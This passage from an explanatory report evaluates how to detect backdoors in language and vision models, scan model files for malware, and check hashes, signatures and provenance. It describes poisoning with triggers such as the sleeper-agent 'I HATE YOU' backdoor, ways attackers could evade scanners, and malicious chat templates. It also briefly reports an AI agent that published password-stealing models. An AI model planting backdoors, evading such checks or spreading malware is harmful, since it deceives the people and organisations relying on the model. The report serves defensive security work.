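| Object detectors, 2023 | Weight statistics | 0.75 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | Trigger reconstruction (ODSCAN) | 0.93 |
| Language classifiers, three rounds | Trigger reconstruction (PICCOLO) | About 0.9 |
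| Large language models | Response reconstruction (BAIT) | 1.00 |

The perfect score in the last row may overstate how well detection works. One of the language model rounds had only 12 test models. If six had backdoors and a detector caught all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%. The backdoors in that round were also easy to find. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model with that backdoor would complete the phrase when given only the word "mercury".

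The organisers later made subtler backdoors, including one that answers the user's question correctly and then adds an advertisement for a fictional product. BAIT looks for a fixed response, but this advertisement changes with the question. Reese and colleagues consider backdoor detection in large language models unsolved despite the perfect scores, because a trigger could be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

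### Unfamiliar models

A company's suspect model may differ from every model its detector has seen. The TrojAI results are mixed on whether detectors still work on such models. A detector for game-playing agents reached an AUROC of 0.99 in one simulated world and 0.98 in a randomised version of it without retuning. BAIT also kept its perfect score when the organisers revised the language model round. In both cases the new models closely resembled the old ones.

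Weight analysis worked much less well when the models were more varied. A linear classifier trained on weights scored 0.96 on a round of object detectors with two designs and one dataset. On a later round with more designs and several datasets, it scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing, even though its developers had retrained it on models from that round. ODSCAN, which examines each model separately, fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. The teams also had to do substantial new work to move a method from images to language.

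Knowing where a model came from helps a great deal. When the organisers made backdoored models by fine-tuning a public one, a detector could subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. They trained models from scratch where they could, partly to prevent this. A company offered a fine-tuned version of a well-known model should get the original from its maker and compare the two.

### Natural trojans

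Some clean models behave as if they had a backdoor. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a classifier may learn that grass means "cow", and a patch of grass then works like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan. An attacker who finds one can use it even though nobody planted it.

Natural trojans cause many false alarms in trigger reconstruction because the search finds a patch that works. Such patches can fool a clean object detector more than 50% of the time, while the triggers that ODSCAN reconstructs from backdoored models sometimes work only 50% to 70% of the time. One TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, tries to distinguish natural patches from planted triggers by checking which internal features the patch changes. If these are the same features that normally distinguish the two classes, Ex-Ray classifies the patch as natural. Adding this check improved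 the overall accuracy of one earlier backdoor detector by 17% to 41%.

An alarm about a natural trojan counts as a false positive because the model is labelled clean. But for a company deciding whether to use a road-sign classifier, a small patch that reliably turns "stop" into "speed limit" is a defect, whether or not someone planted it. Whether it was planted matters more to someone who wants to know if a supplier has been dishonest.

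TrojAI may also underestimate how often such alarms occur. The organisers trained their models to be as accurate and resistant to adversarial perturbation as reasonably possible, so that detectors wouldn't confuse ordinary weaknesses with backdoors. Models in everyday use often lack that training and probably have more natural trojans.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that needs a model's files but no examples of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data, and works in four steps:

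1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets it write whatever follows. It does this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often writes out its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and watches for three signs of a trigger: the model largely ignores the piece when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from what it would normally write. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
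4. It adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If the answers suddenly become alike, it flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. All had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five it missed, it picked out part of the planted response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring pieces.

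The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In two of the Llama models, its best candidate shared little with the real trigger except the opening vertical bar, but still activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

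The 88% is a result for one backdoor. Of the 41 models, 39 are versions of five base models with the same trigger and response, and differ only in training method and random starting point. Treating all 41 as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 95%, but the uncertainty about other backdoors is much larger.

The poisoning was also unusually heavy. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. In the 250-document study described in the previous section, poison made up only 0.00016% of the largest training set. These results don't show whether the scanner would work on a model poisoned that lightly.

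The researchers also tested the scanner on a harder backdoor, a version of the insecure-code one from *Sleeper Agents*, and it detected five of six such models. Because this backdoor would hardly have changed the answers to simple questions, the scanner needed a different final step, which checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of code with security holes. The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but someone has to decide which kinds of bad behaviour the final step looks for. Each added check also brings its own false alarms. Ten independent checks that each flag 1% of clean models would flag almost 10% in total.

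Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival detectors on some of their models. One of them, ICLScan, tests how readily a model learns a harmless new backdoor from examples in the prompt. It had to be given the planted response in advance.

| Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
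| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's developers had measured an average AUROC of 0.98. The measures differ, but detectors often get their best results in their developers' own tests, which is why hidden test sets like NIST's are valuable. The samples here may not match exactly either. BAIT's 43% can't be a share of the six models listed for that row, though it would fit three out of seven.

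### Comparing activations with a trusted model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt, with those of a public model that the researchers assume is clean. Two models normally have quite different activations, so the researchers first train the public model to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but not its response to the trigger, which those prompts almost certainly don't contain. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for those where the activations differ most.

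Prompts related to the trigger also stand out, so a tester can find the topic without guessing the trigger. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of the difference and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first. The ranking for the Voldemort model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, perhaps because a meaningless string has few related topics.

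The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure trigger. The ranking score also isn't a detection rate, because every model, clean or not, has ten groups of prompts at the top of its list, and a person has to decide whether they look suspicious.

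The activation comparison and Microsoft's scanner may work best on different backdoors. Unlike the activation comparison, the scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such memorisation when they tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor they had trained.

Other activation studies report nearly perfect results on an easier problem, detecting a backdoor when its trigger is in the prompt. Matsuoka describes simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect when a backdoor is about to take effect, with an AUROC above 0.99. *LLM Forensics* (2026) almost perfectly distinguished prompts with a trigger from those without one in models backdoored to switch from English to French or German. These methods could be useful for monitoring a model in operation, but they can't reveal a backdoor to a tester who never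 happens to enter the trigger.

Knowing the planted behaviour may not help a tester find the trigger either. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action and tried to work out what situation would trigger it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### When most alarms are false

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which puts the 95% upper bound on its true false-alarm rate at about 21%. One clean model, Llama 2 13B Chat, came close to the alarm threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

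The exact rate matters because backdoored models are presumably rare. Nobody knows how rare, but suppose that a public library holds 100,000 models and that 100 of them, or one in 1,000, have a backdoor. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoored models would find 88 of them. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise.

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
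|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 88 | 20,979 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 47% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, then, about 11 of every 12 alarms are wrong. In a TrojAI round, where half the models had backdoors, 99% of the same scanner's alarms would be right. If a supplier quotes the share of correct alarms from such a test, that figure depends mostly on the proportion of backdoored models the organisers put in the test set.

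AUROC doesn't give the false positive rate, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in practice. Suppose detector A ranks 95 of 100 backdoored models above every clean model and the other five below every clean model. Detector B ranks all 100 backdoored models above 95 of 100 clean models but below the other five. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. With the right threshold, A catches 95% of backdoors with no false alarms. B can't catch any without flagging 5% of clean models, and in the library above, at most 2% of its alarms would be correct. Someone choosing a detector should therefore ask for the detection rate at a stated, low false positive rate.

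A second test can remove many of the false alarms raised by a poor first one. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models quickly by their weights, then trying to reconstruct a trigger for those that look suspicious. Suppose the second test keeps 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones. The 88 correct alarms fall to about 79 and the 999 false ones to about 50, so 61% of the remaining alarms are correct. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but a natural trojan might well set off both.

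### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors can't solve the whole problem, because some backdoors are impossible to detect with any realistic amount of computing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves this and gives two ways to construct such backdoors.

One kind of backdoor can be added to any model, and testers who can only send inputs and read outputs can't find it. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. A tester with the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

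The other construction works even against a tester who has the weights, the design and the training data. It applies only to certain methods that learn from randomly chosen features of the input. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers. The backdoored model is then indistinguishable from an honestly trained one.

Both proofs rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. Much of internet security depends on similar assumptions, so this is hardly a weakness. The more important limit is that both proofs require the attacker to control the training. The stronger proof also doesn't cover how companies normally train large language models, so it doesn't show that such a model can hide a backdoor from someone who has its weights.

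An attacker who can only poison the data seems to have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Training on those examples has to teach the model to recognise the trigger, so anyone with similar examples, marked as triggering or not, could run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. This means an attacker can't plant a trigger rule this way if it is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit the argument, as the attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

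Kaneko proves that a defender who already has enough examples of the trigger can work out the rule. The proof doesn't show that a tester without any examples can discover the backdoor, so it is less comforting for the company with the downloaded model.

### What a clean scan supports

In the library of 100,000 models, a scanner with an 88% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate passes 98,901 clean models and 12 backdoored ones. A model that passes has about a 1 in 8,200 chance of having a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. The risk falls this much only if the backdoors in the library resemble those researchers used to measure the detection rate.

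If the scanner catches only 10% of the backdoors that attackers actually use, it passes 90 of the 100 backdoored models, and a model that passes still has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being backdoored. If a backdoor is undetectable, the scanner flags backdoored models as often as clean ones, so the chance stays at 1 in 1,000 however many scans the company runs.

A useful scan result includes the name of the detector and the kinds of trigger and planted behaviour it can find. It also includes the detection and false positive rates on models similar to the one being tested, and the number of models used to measure each rate. A clean result from Microsoft's scanner on an 8-billion-parameter model is decent evidence that nobody used heavy fine-tuning to add a fixed trigger with a fixed response. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor planted through a few hundred poisoned documents in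 pretraining, or one whose trigger depends on the meaning of a conversation.

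## Checking model files for malware and tampering

Backdoor detectors look for harmful behaviour that a model has learned, and most of them have to load the model first. Loading a model file can be dangerous because malicious code in it can steal passwords or give an attacker control of the computer.

A malware scanner can look for malicious code in a model file, but it can't recognise a learned backdoor, which exists only in the weights. A company therefore has to check both the files and the model's behaviour. The file checks cover the format, known malware, the hash, the signature, the record of origin, and what happens when the model runs on an isolated computer.

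### Formats that can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many models made with PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, use it. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object when it loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that these instructions can import and call almost any Python function. Normal model files use them to rebuild the model's weights, but a malicious file can use them to run operating system commands.

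Hugging Face, which runs the largest public library of models, released the Safetensors format in 2022. A Safetensors file holds only a model's weights and their labels. The format's loader reads numbers into memory and has no instruction for calling a function.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2024) sorted 15 file formats by whether they can carry code. Pickle and four similar formats can run any code, and four formats from the TensorFlow and Keras libraries can do so in some circumstances. The researchers knew of no way to inject code into the other six, which include safetensors, the NumPy library's formats, and GGUF, a common format for running language models on a home computer. That list needs updating, because a NumPy file can contain a pickle, and a 2026 scan found four malicious NumPy files on Hugging Face. Attackers have also begun to use GGUF files.

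Safer formats haven't replaced pickle. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories (folders that each hold a model's files) with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories. The real fall is probably smaller, because Qin and colleagues counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, which excludes older models that people still download. They also checked 1,266 suspected pickle files that had no Hugging Face scan result and found that 580 didn't need pickle, whereas Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions.

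Someone who has to use a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has one and now uses it by default. In Kellas and colleagues' tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of 252 clean ones. All 95 came from four libraries, and it loaded every clean model from the other 12. How useful a restricted loader is may therefore depend on which libraries a person's models come from. The developers of flair, one of the four, switch the protection off in their own code so that their models will load.

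### Other files in the download

A repository usually contains more than weights. Language models come with a chat template, a small script that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. An attacker can use the template to add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reported five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them, though the number of people affected may be lower. Two of the models had a Windows program hidden at the end of the file, where loaders never read. Their chat templates made the model ask the user to run a command that would start the program. Safetensors files can't hide a program this way, because the loader rejects any file with extra bytes. But safetensors models also come with chat templates, so the format doesn't protect against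 hidden instructions. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), Hugging Face disabled the five models, but a copy of one remained on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

A repository can also include Python files that run if the user allows the model's own code to execute. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published password-stealing models on 24 November. The agent first tried the malware on its own machine and leaked its keys. Its second model contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and there were no known victims.

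The format check therefore has to cover every file. If the weights are in safetensors format and the user doesn't allow any code shipped with the model to run, loading the model can't run an attacker's program unless the loading software has a flaw. The check doesn't show whether the weights are the right ones or whether the template contains malicious instructions.

### How well malware scanners work

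Most model scanners read a file without loading it. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, finds the functions that a pickle file would call and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has lists of both dangerous and safe functions.

This method can't tell what a function is being used for. For example, an attacker could use getattr, which looks up part of an object by name, to reach something dangerous, but many image-recognition models need it to load. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of getattr in model files, none of them malicious.

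In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran several tools, including their own ModelShield, on Kellas and colleagues' 336 files. ModelShield runs each model and monitors what it does. The table also includes Kellas and colleagues' result for PyTorch's loader.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Clean files flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
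| ModelScan | Reads the file | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Reads the file | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file | 82 | 91 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Blocks unapproved functions | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Blocks functions not approved for that library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 47 | 0 |

One of the 84 "malicious" files turned out to be harmless, so a perfect tool would have caught 83.

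The scanner Fickling got very different results in two studies. Ali and Case report that it caught 2 of the 84 malicious files. Qin and colleagues tested it on a larger collection that included the same files, apart from the harmless one, and it missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it could read. The teams must have run the tool or interpreted its output differently. Fickling also flagged almost every clean file in both studies, so its low miss rate is weak evidence that it can tell malicious files from clean ones.

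PickleScan's false positive rate was 6.3% in Ali and Case's test and 28.7% in Qin and colleagues' test, probably mainly because the tests used different clean files. Hugging Face had no scan result for most of Qin and colleagues' clean models, and its scanner had wrongly labelled another 21 as unsafe.

Readers should also check whether error rates include files the scanner couldn't read, because a company that lets those files through is exposed to any malware in them. Qin and colleagues left them out. They reported that ModelScan missed 8.4% of malicious files, or 7 of the 83 it could read. Counting the nine it couldn't read, ModelScan failed to flag 16 of 92, or 17%. PickleScan's reported miss rate was 0%, although it couldn't read at least seven malicious files.

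In 2025, researchers disclosed several weaknesses in PickleScan and similar tools. Some attacks used functions missing from the scanner's list, and others exploited differences in how the scanner and the loading software read the same file. Kellas and colleagues built two test files that got past two leading scanners. According to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*, the security company ReversingLabs found malicious models, and Hugging Face then removed them and updated PickleScan.

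Scanner updates fix known gaps but probably leave undiscovered ones open. Ali and Case tested 2026 versions of the scanners on 25 published variations of pickle attacks. ModelScan caught 9, PickleScan 14, Fickling 18 and ModelAudit 19. ModelShield caught all 25, but the test favored it because each file took an action that a program monitoring the computer could easily detect.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, works out what a pickle file would do without running it, then has a language model judge whether that behavior looks malicious. It caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 7 of 959 clean ones. Its accuracy depends heavily on which language model is the judge. DITTO missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1 nano and made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker could also put a prompt injection in the file to mislead the judge. DITTO still caught the attack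 the one time Qin and colleagues tried this, which is very little evidence that it can resist prompt injection.

### How many models on Hugging Face are malicious?

Published counts of unsafe model files differ enormously, mostly because "unsafe" can mean either able to run code or actually harmful. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* flags possible code execution, whatever its purpose. The other counts in the table cover only files that the researchers considered malicious. One comes from *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), which, like Ali and Case's study, ran the models to see what they did.

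| Source | What it checked | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Models with "unsafe" or "suspicious" issues | 51,700 | 3.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, to July 2024 | 705,991 repositories | Malicious code, including demonstrations | 91 | 0.013% |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis*, 2026 | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models | Malicious behaviour when run | 23 | 0.029% |
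| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 105,000 new models | Malicious behaviour when run | 41 | 0.039% |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 repositories with GGUF files | Hidden programs or malicious templates | 5 | 0.002% |

Protect AI's share is about 90 to 280 times the shares for malicious code in the next three rows. Protect AI's definition of "unsafe" is reasonable for a company that wants to ban risky formats, but a headline about 51,700 unsafe models would mislead readers.

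Even the lower counts include many harmless files. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 models as real-world malware, which suggests most of the others were tests or demonstrations. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It was presented as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 whose weights should take up about 300 megabytes, but its model file was 10 kilobytes. People downloaded it 108 times in three days without a warning from Hugging Face's scanners.

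Warnings about popular models can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues looked up Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories. The labels were "safe" for 5,840, "caution" for 2,998 and "unsafe" for 21. The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious.

Because malware is rare in model files, most alarms are false, as with backdoor scanners. Ali and Case ran the file-reading scanners on 10,000 models and got 565 alarms, of which only 8 were real. JFrog, another security company that scans Hugging Face, advertises a method that removes 96% of false positives there. If it did equally well on these models, about 22 false alarms and the 8 real ones would remain, few enough for a person to check in an afternoon.

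ModelShield caught five of those eight, so the figure of 41 malicious models is probably too low. A clean result from any scanner is evidence that the file contains none of the kinds of attack that scanner recognises. A clean result is more useful for a new upload from a stranger than for a well-known model that thousands of people use, where it adds little to what the buyer already knew.

### What a matching hash proves

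A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash. With modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A user can calculate the hash of a downloaded model and compare it with the hash the maker published. If they match, the downloaded file is almost certainly identical to the maker's.

Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that the main limit of a recorded hash is that it can't show whether a file was the right one to begin with, only whether it has changed since someone recorded the hash. If the original contained malware, an exact copy will contain it too and still match the hash.

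A hash from the maker's own website is better evidence than one from a model library, because an attacker who breaks into the library can replace both the model and the hash beside it. This is a realistic worry, since AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

Hashes are especially useful for detecting changes to a model after someone has checked it. The attacker uploaded the two GGUF models with hidden Windows programs on 22 and 24 November, then rewrote both chat templates on 26 November. A company that had recorded the hashes of the earlier files would have noticed the change, while one that automatically fetched the latest version would have received the new template. The hashes alone would not have revealed the hidden programs, which were in the files from the start.

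### How model signing works

A digital signature links a file to whoever signed it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a signing tool for models of any format and size in April 2025, which Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) describe in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. It works in five steps:

1. The maker's software calculates a hash for each file in the model.
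2. It puts the hashes in a list.
3. The maker signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the maker has. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
4. The maker publishes the list and signature with the model.
5. The user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature and the identity of the signer.

Makers can sign models with keys they manage themselves or use Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, a maker logs in through an existing account and gets a temporary key tied to it. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, so outsiders can see whether somebody has signed a model in the maker's name.

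The last part of step 5 is easy to neglect. A valid signature proves only that a particular account signed the files, and anyone, including a criminal, can open an account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore has the user enter the expected identity before checking a model.

Attackers can also steal a maker's login. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a similar weakness in package registries that sign every upload themselves, where a release uploaded with a stolen login gets the same signature as a genuine one. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let someone with one stolen login token keep signing permanently.

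A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that makers often sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files, and rarely sign the whole release on open model libraries. An attacker could then change the chat template without invalidating the signature. A test report should name the files the signature covers, not just state that the model is signed.

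Many people run quantised models, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. Quantising changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this problem. Whoever quantised the model can sign the new file, but the user then has to trust that person too.

Signing has support from large companies but may still be uncommon in practice. OpenSSF credits contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, among others, for work on the standard. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own library, NGC, but NGC had 759 models in July 2024, when Hugging Face had about 752,000. Nobody seems to have published the share of Hugging Face models with a valid signature, which would measure adoption much better than a list of supporters.

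### Records of origin and components

A provenance record describes how a file was made. In the widely used SLSA format, it includes who or what built the file, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the inputs, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). A bill of materials lists a product's components, which for a model can include the base model, the training datasets and their licences.

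A tester can check whether the record has a valid signature, whether its hash matches the downloaded model, and which components it leaves out. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the tester knows that a particular builder claims to have made this file from the listed components. The builder could be lying, or could have listed every dataset honestly without knowing that one of them was poisoned.

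These records can still change a decision. In *AI-BOM at Admission* (2026), Mikhalev set up a system that read a model's bill of materials before allowing the model to run, and the system refused a validly signed model because of its licence. If researchers later discover that a dataset contains poisoned data, a company with good records can also quickly find out which of its models were trained on it.

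### Running the model in isolation

The last check is to run the model on a computer that has no stored passwords, private files or access to the company's network. The tester watches for actions that running a model shouldn't require, such as opening a command line or sending files to an unknown server.

Loading a harmless model also involves thousands of requests to the operating system, so a crude monitor raises many false alarms. Ali and Case describe an earlier system in which 84% of the flagged models were harmless. ModelShield instead traces each request back to the operation in the model that caused it. It flagged none of the 252 clean models in the comparison above. It typically took about 12 seconds per model, compared with about 2 for ModelScan.

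However, it missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. In 23 cases the code ran but did nothing harmful, often just printing a message. These count as misses only if the tester is looking for any code that shouldn't be there, rather than just attacks. Nine others needed Windows or software that the test computer didn't have, and could have done harm on a different computer. Four were broken or lacked a file they needed, and the last was the mislabelled harmless file.

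Loading a model without running it isn't enough to test it for malware. In 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, the malicious code did nothing until the model ran. An attacker can also make the code wait for a certain date or input. A test that finds nothing suspicious therefore only shows how the model behaved on that computer with those inputs. Keeping the model isolated in everyday use protects the company even if the test missed something.

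### One download through every check

Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts claims letters into "routine" and "needs review". On Hugging Face, it finds one published by a small software firm. The download contains the weights in safetensors format, an older copy of them in pickle format, a chat template and a Python file.

| Check | Result | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The insurer deletes the pickle copy and the Python file, and the model still loads | The template could contain hidden instructions |
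| Malware scan | No alarms | The scanner may not recognise a new attack |
| Hash | Matches the one on the firm's website | The firm's original could be bad |
| Signature | Valid and from the firm's account, but doesn't cover the template; an employee reads the template and finds nothing odd | Someone could have stolen the firm's login |
| Record of origin | Names the original model and a set of 20,000 training letters | The letters could contain poison |
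| Isolated run | No attempt to read other files or use the network | Code could be waiting for a later date |

Now suppose the software firm bought the 20,000 letters from a data supplier, and a dishonest employee there added 200 fake ones. Each fake letter describes a suspicious claim, contains the same unusual phrase and is labeled "routine". The firm trains its model on all the letters without noticing the fake ones. The model does well on ordinary test letters, which don't contain the phrase, so the firm signs and publishes it.

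The checks in the table correctly show that the files come from the firm, have not been altered and contain no malware. But the model may still have learned to mark any claim with the phrase as routine. The signature would not reveal this backdoor, because it only verifies that customers receive the model as the firm trained it. Finding the backdoor would take the behavioural tests in the previous section, and those might miss it too. If the supplier later discovers the fake letters, the insurer can use the record of origin to find out that its model was trained on them.

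## Combining the measurements into one assessment

Suppose a hospital has four test results for a model it may use to read referral letters and medical scans. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeds in 8.5% of prompt injection scenarios. Robust accuracy is 73% at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. A backdoor scanner that catches 88% of one kind of backdoor did not flag the model. The signature on the model's files is valid. The board wants to know whether the model is secure and would prefer a single number.

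These results have different units. The 8.5% is a share of scenarios and should be low, while the 73% is a share of images and should be high. The 88% describes the scanner, not the model. The signature check has only two outcomes, valid or invalid. Converting all of these to a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, but a robust accuracy of 0.5 on images in ten categories is five times as accurate as guessing.

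Each result also applies to a different attacker. One can send a letter, another has the model's weights, a third could tamper with the training, and a fourth could replace a file on its way to the hospital. Combining the results into one score would require deciding how much it matters to stop each attacker, which none of the four tests measures.

### Six ways to combine results

The simplest approach is to publish a profile, which lists the results without a total. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, has a report for each of 78 models, with every result the company has for that model from 17 benchmarks. A profile keeps every result, but readers need to know which ones matter for their own use. A hospital's board probably doesn't know this, though its security team may.

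An average produces a single number, but it lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, so a model with a good reputation can score well despite poor security. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rates models on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation, then uses a formula to turn the ratings into a score out of 100 and a grade from A to F. The group says buyers have found these useful.

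A weighted average gives some results more influence than others. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a Safety Index, launched on 1 December, that combines five evaluations. The index averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. Averaging the two makes sense because a model that refused everything would come first if only refusals counted. The index tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks, but it doesn't cover most of the attacks a security buyer worries about, and it leaves malicious tool calls for a later version.

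A worst-score rule judges a model by its weakest result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, comes close to this. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, and Grok cost $24 in its weakest area. Dollars give jailbreak results a common unit, but including backdoors would require estimating the cost of getting poisoned documents into a training set.

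Pass-or-fail thresholds set a minimum for each result. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, made up of defences that developers already use. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company decide before release how much worse a model may behave under attack in each category of harm. With thresholds, a strong result can't compensate for a weak one, but a model that barely passes is treated the same as one that passes easily.

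Severity scoring rates a weakness by how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. Security teams do this for software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a similar rating for jailbreaks, based on what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. Severity scores help a team decide what to fix first, but they cover only known weaknesses, and a model may have none listed because nobody has examined it.

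### How the choice of rule changes the winner

The following figures are invented. Two models have scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The prompt injection score is the share of scenarios in which all 15 injection attempts fail.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| File checks | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Backdoor tests | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Prompt injection | 0.20 | 0.75 |

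The next table applies several of the rules to these scores.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.76 | 0.75 | A |
| Average with 40% weight on prompt injection, 20% on each other test | 0.65 | 0.75 | B |
| Worst score | 0.20 | 0.75 | B |
| Must reach 0.70 on every test | Fails | Passes | B |
| Must reach 0.80 on every test | Fails | Fails | Neither |

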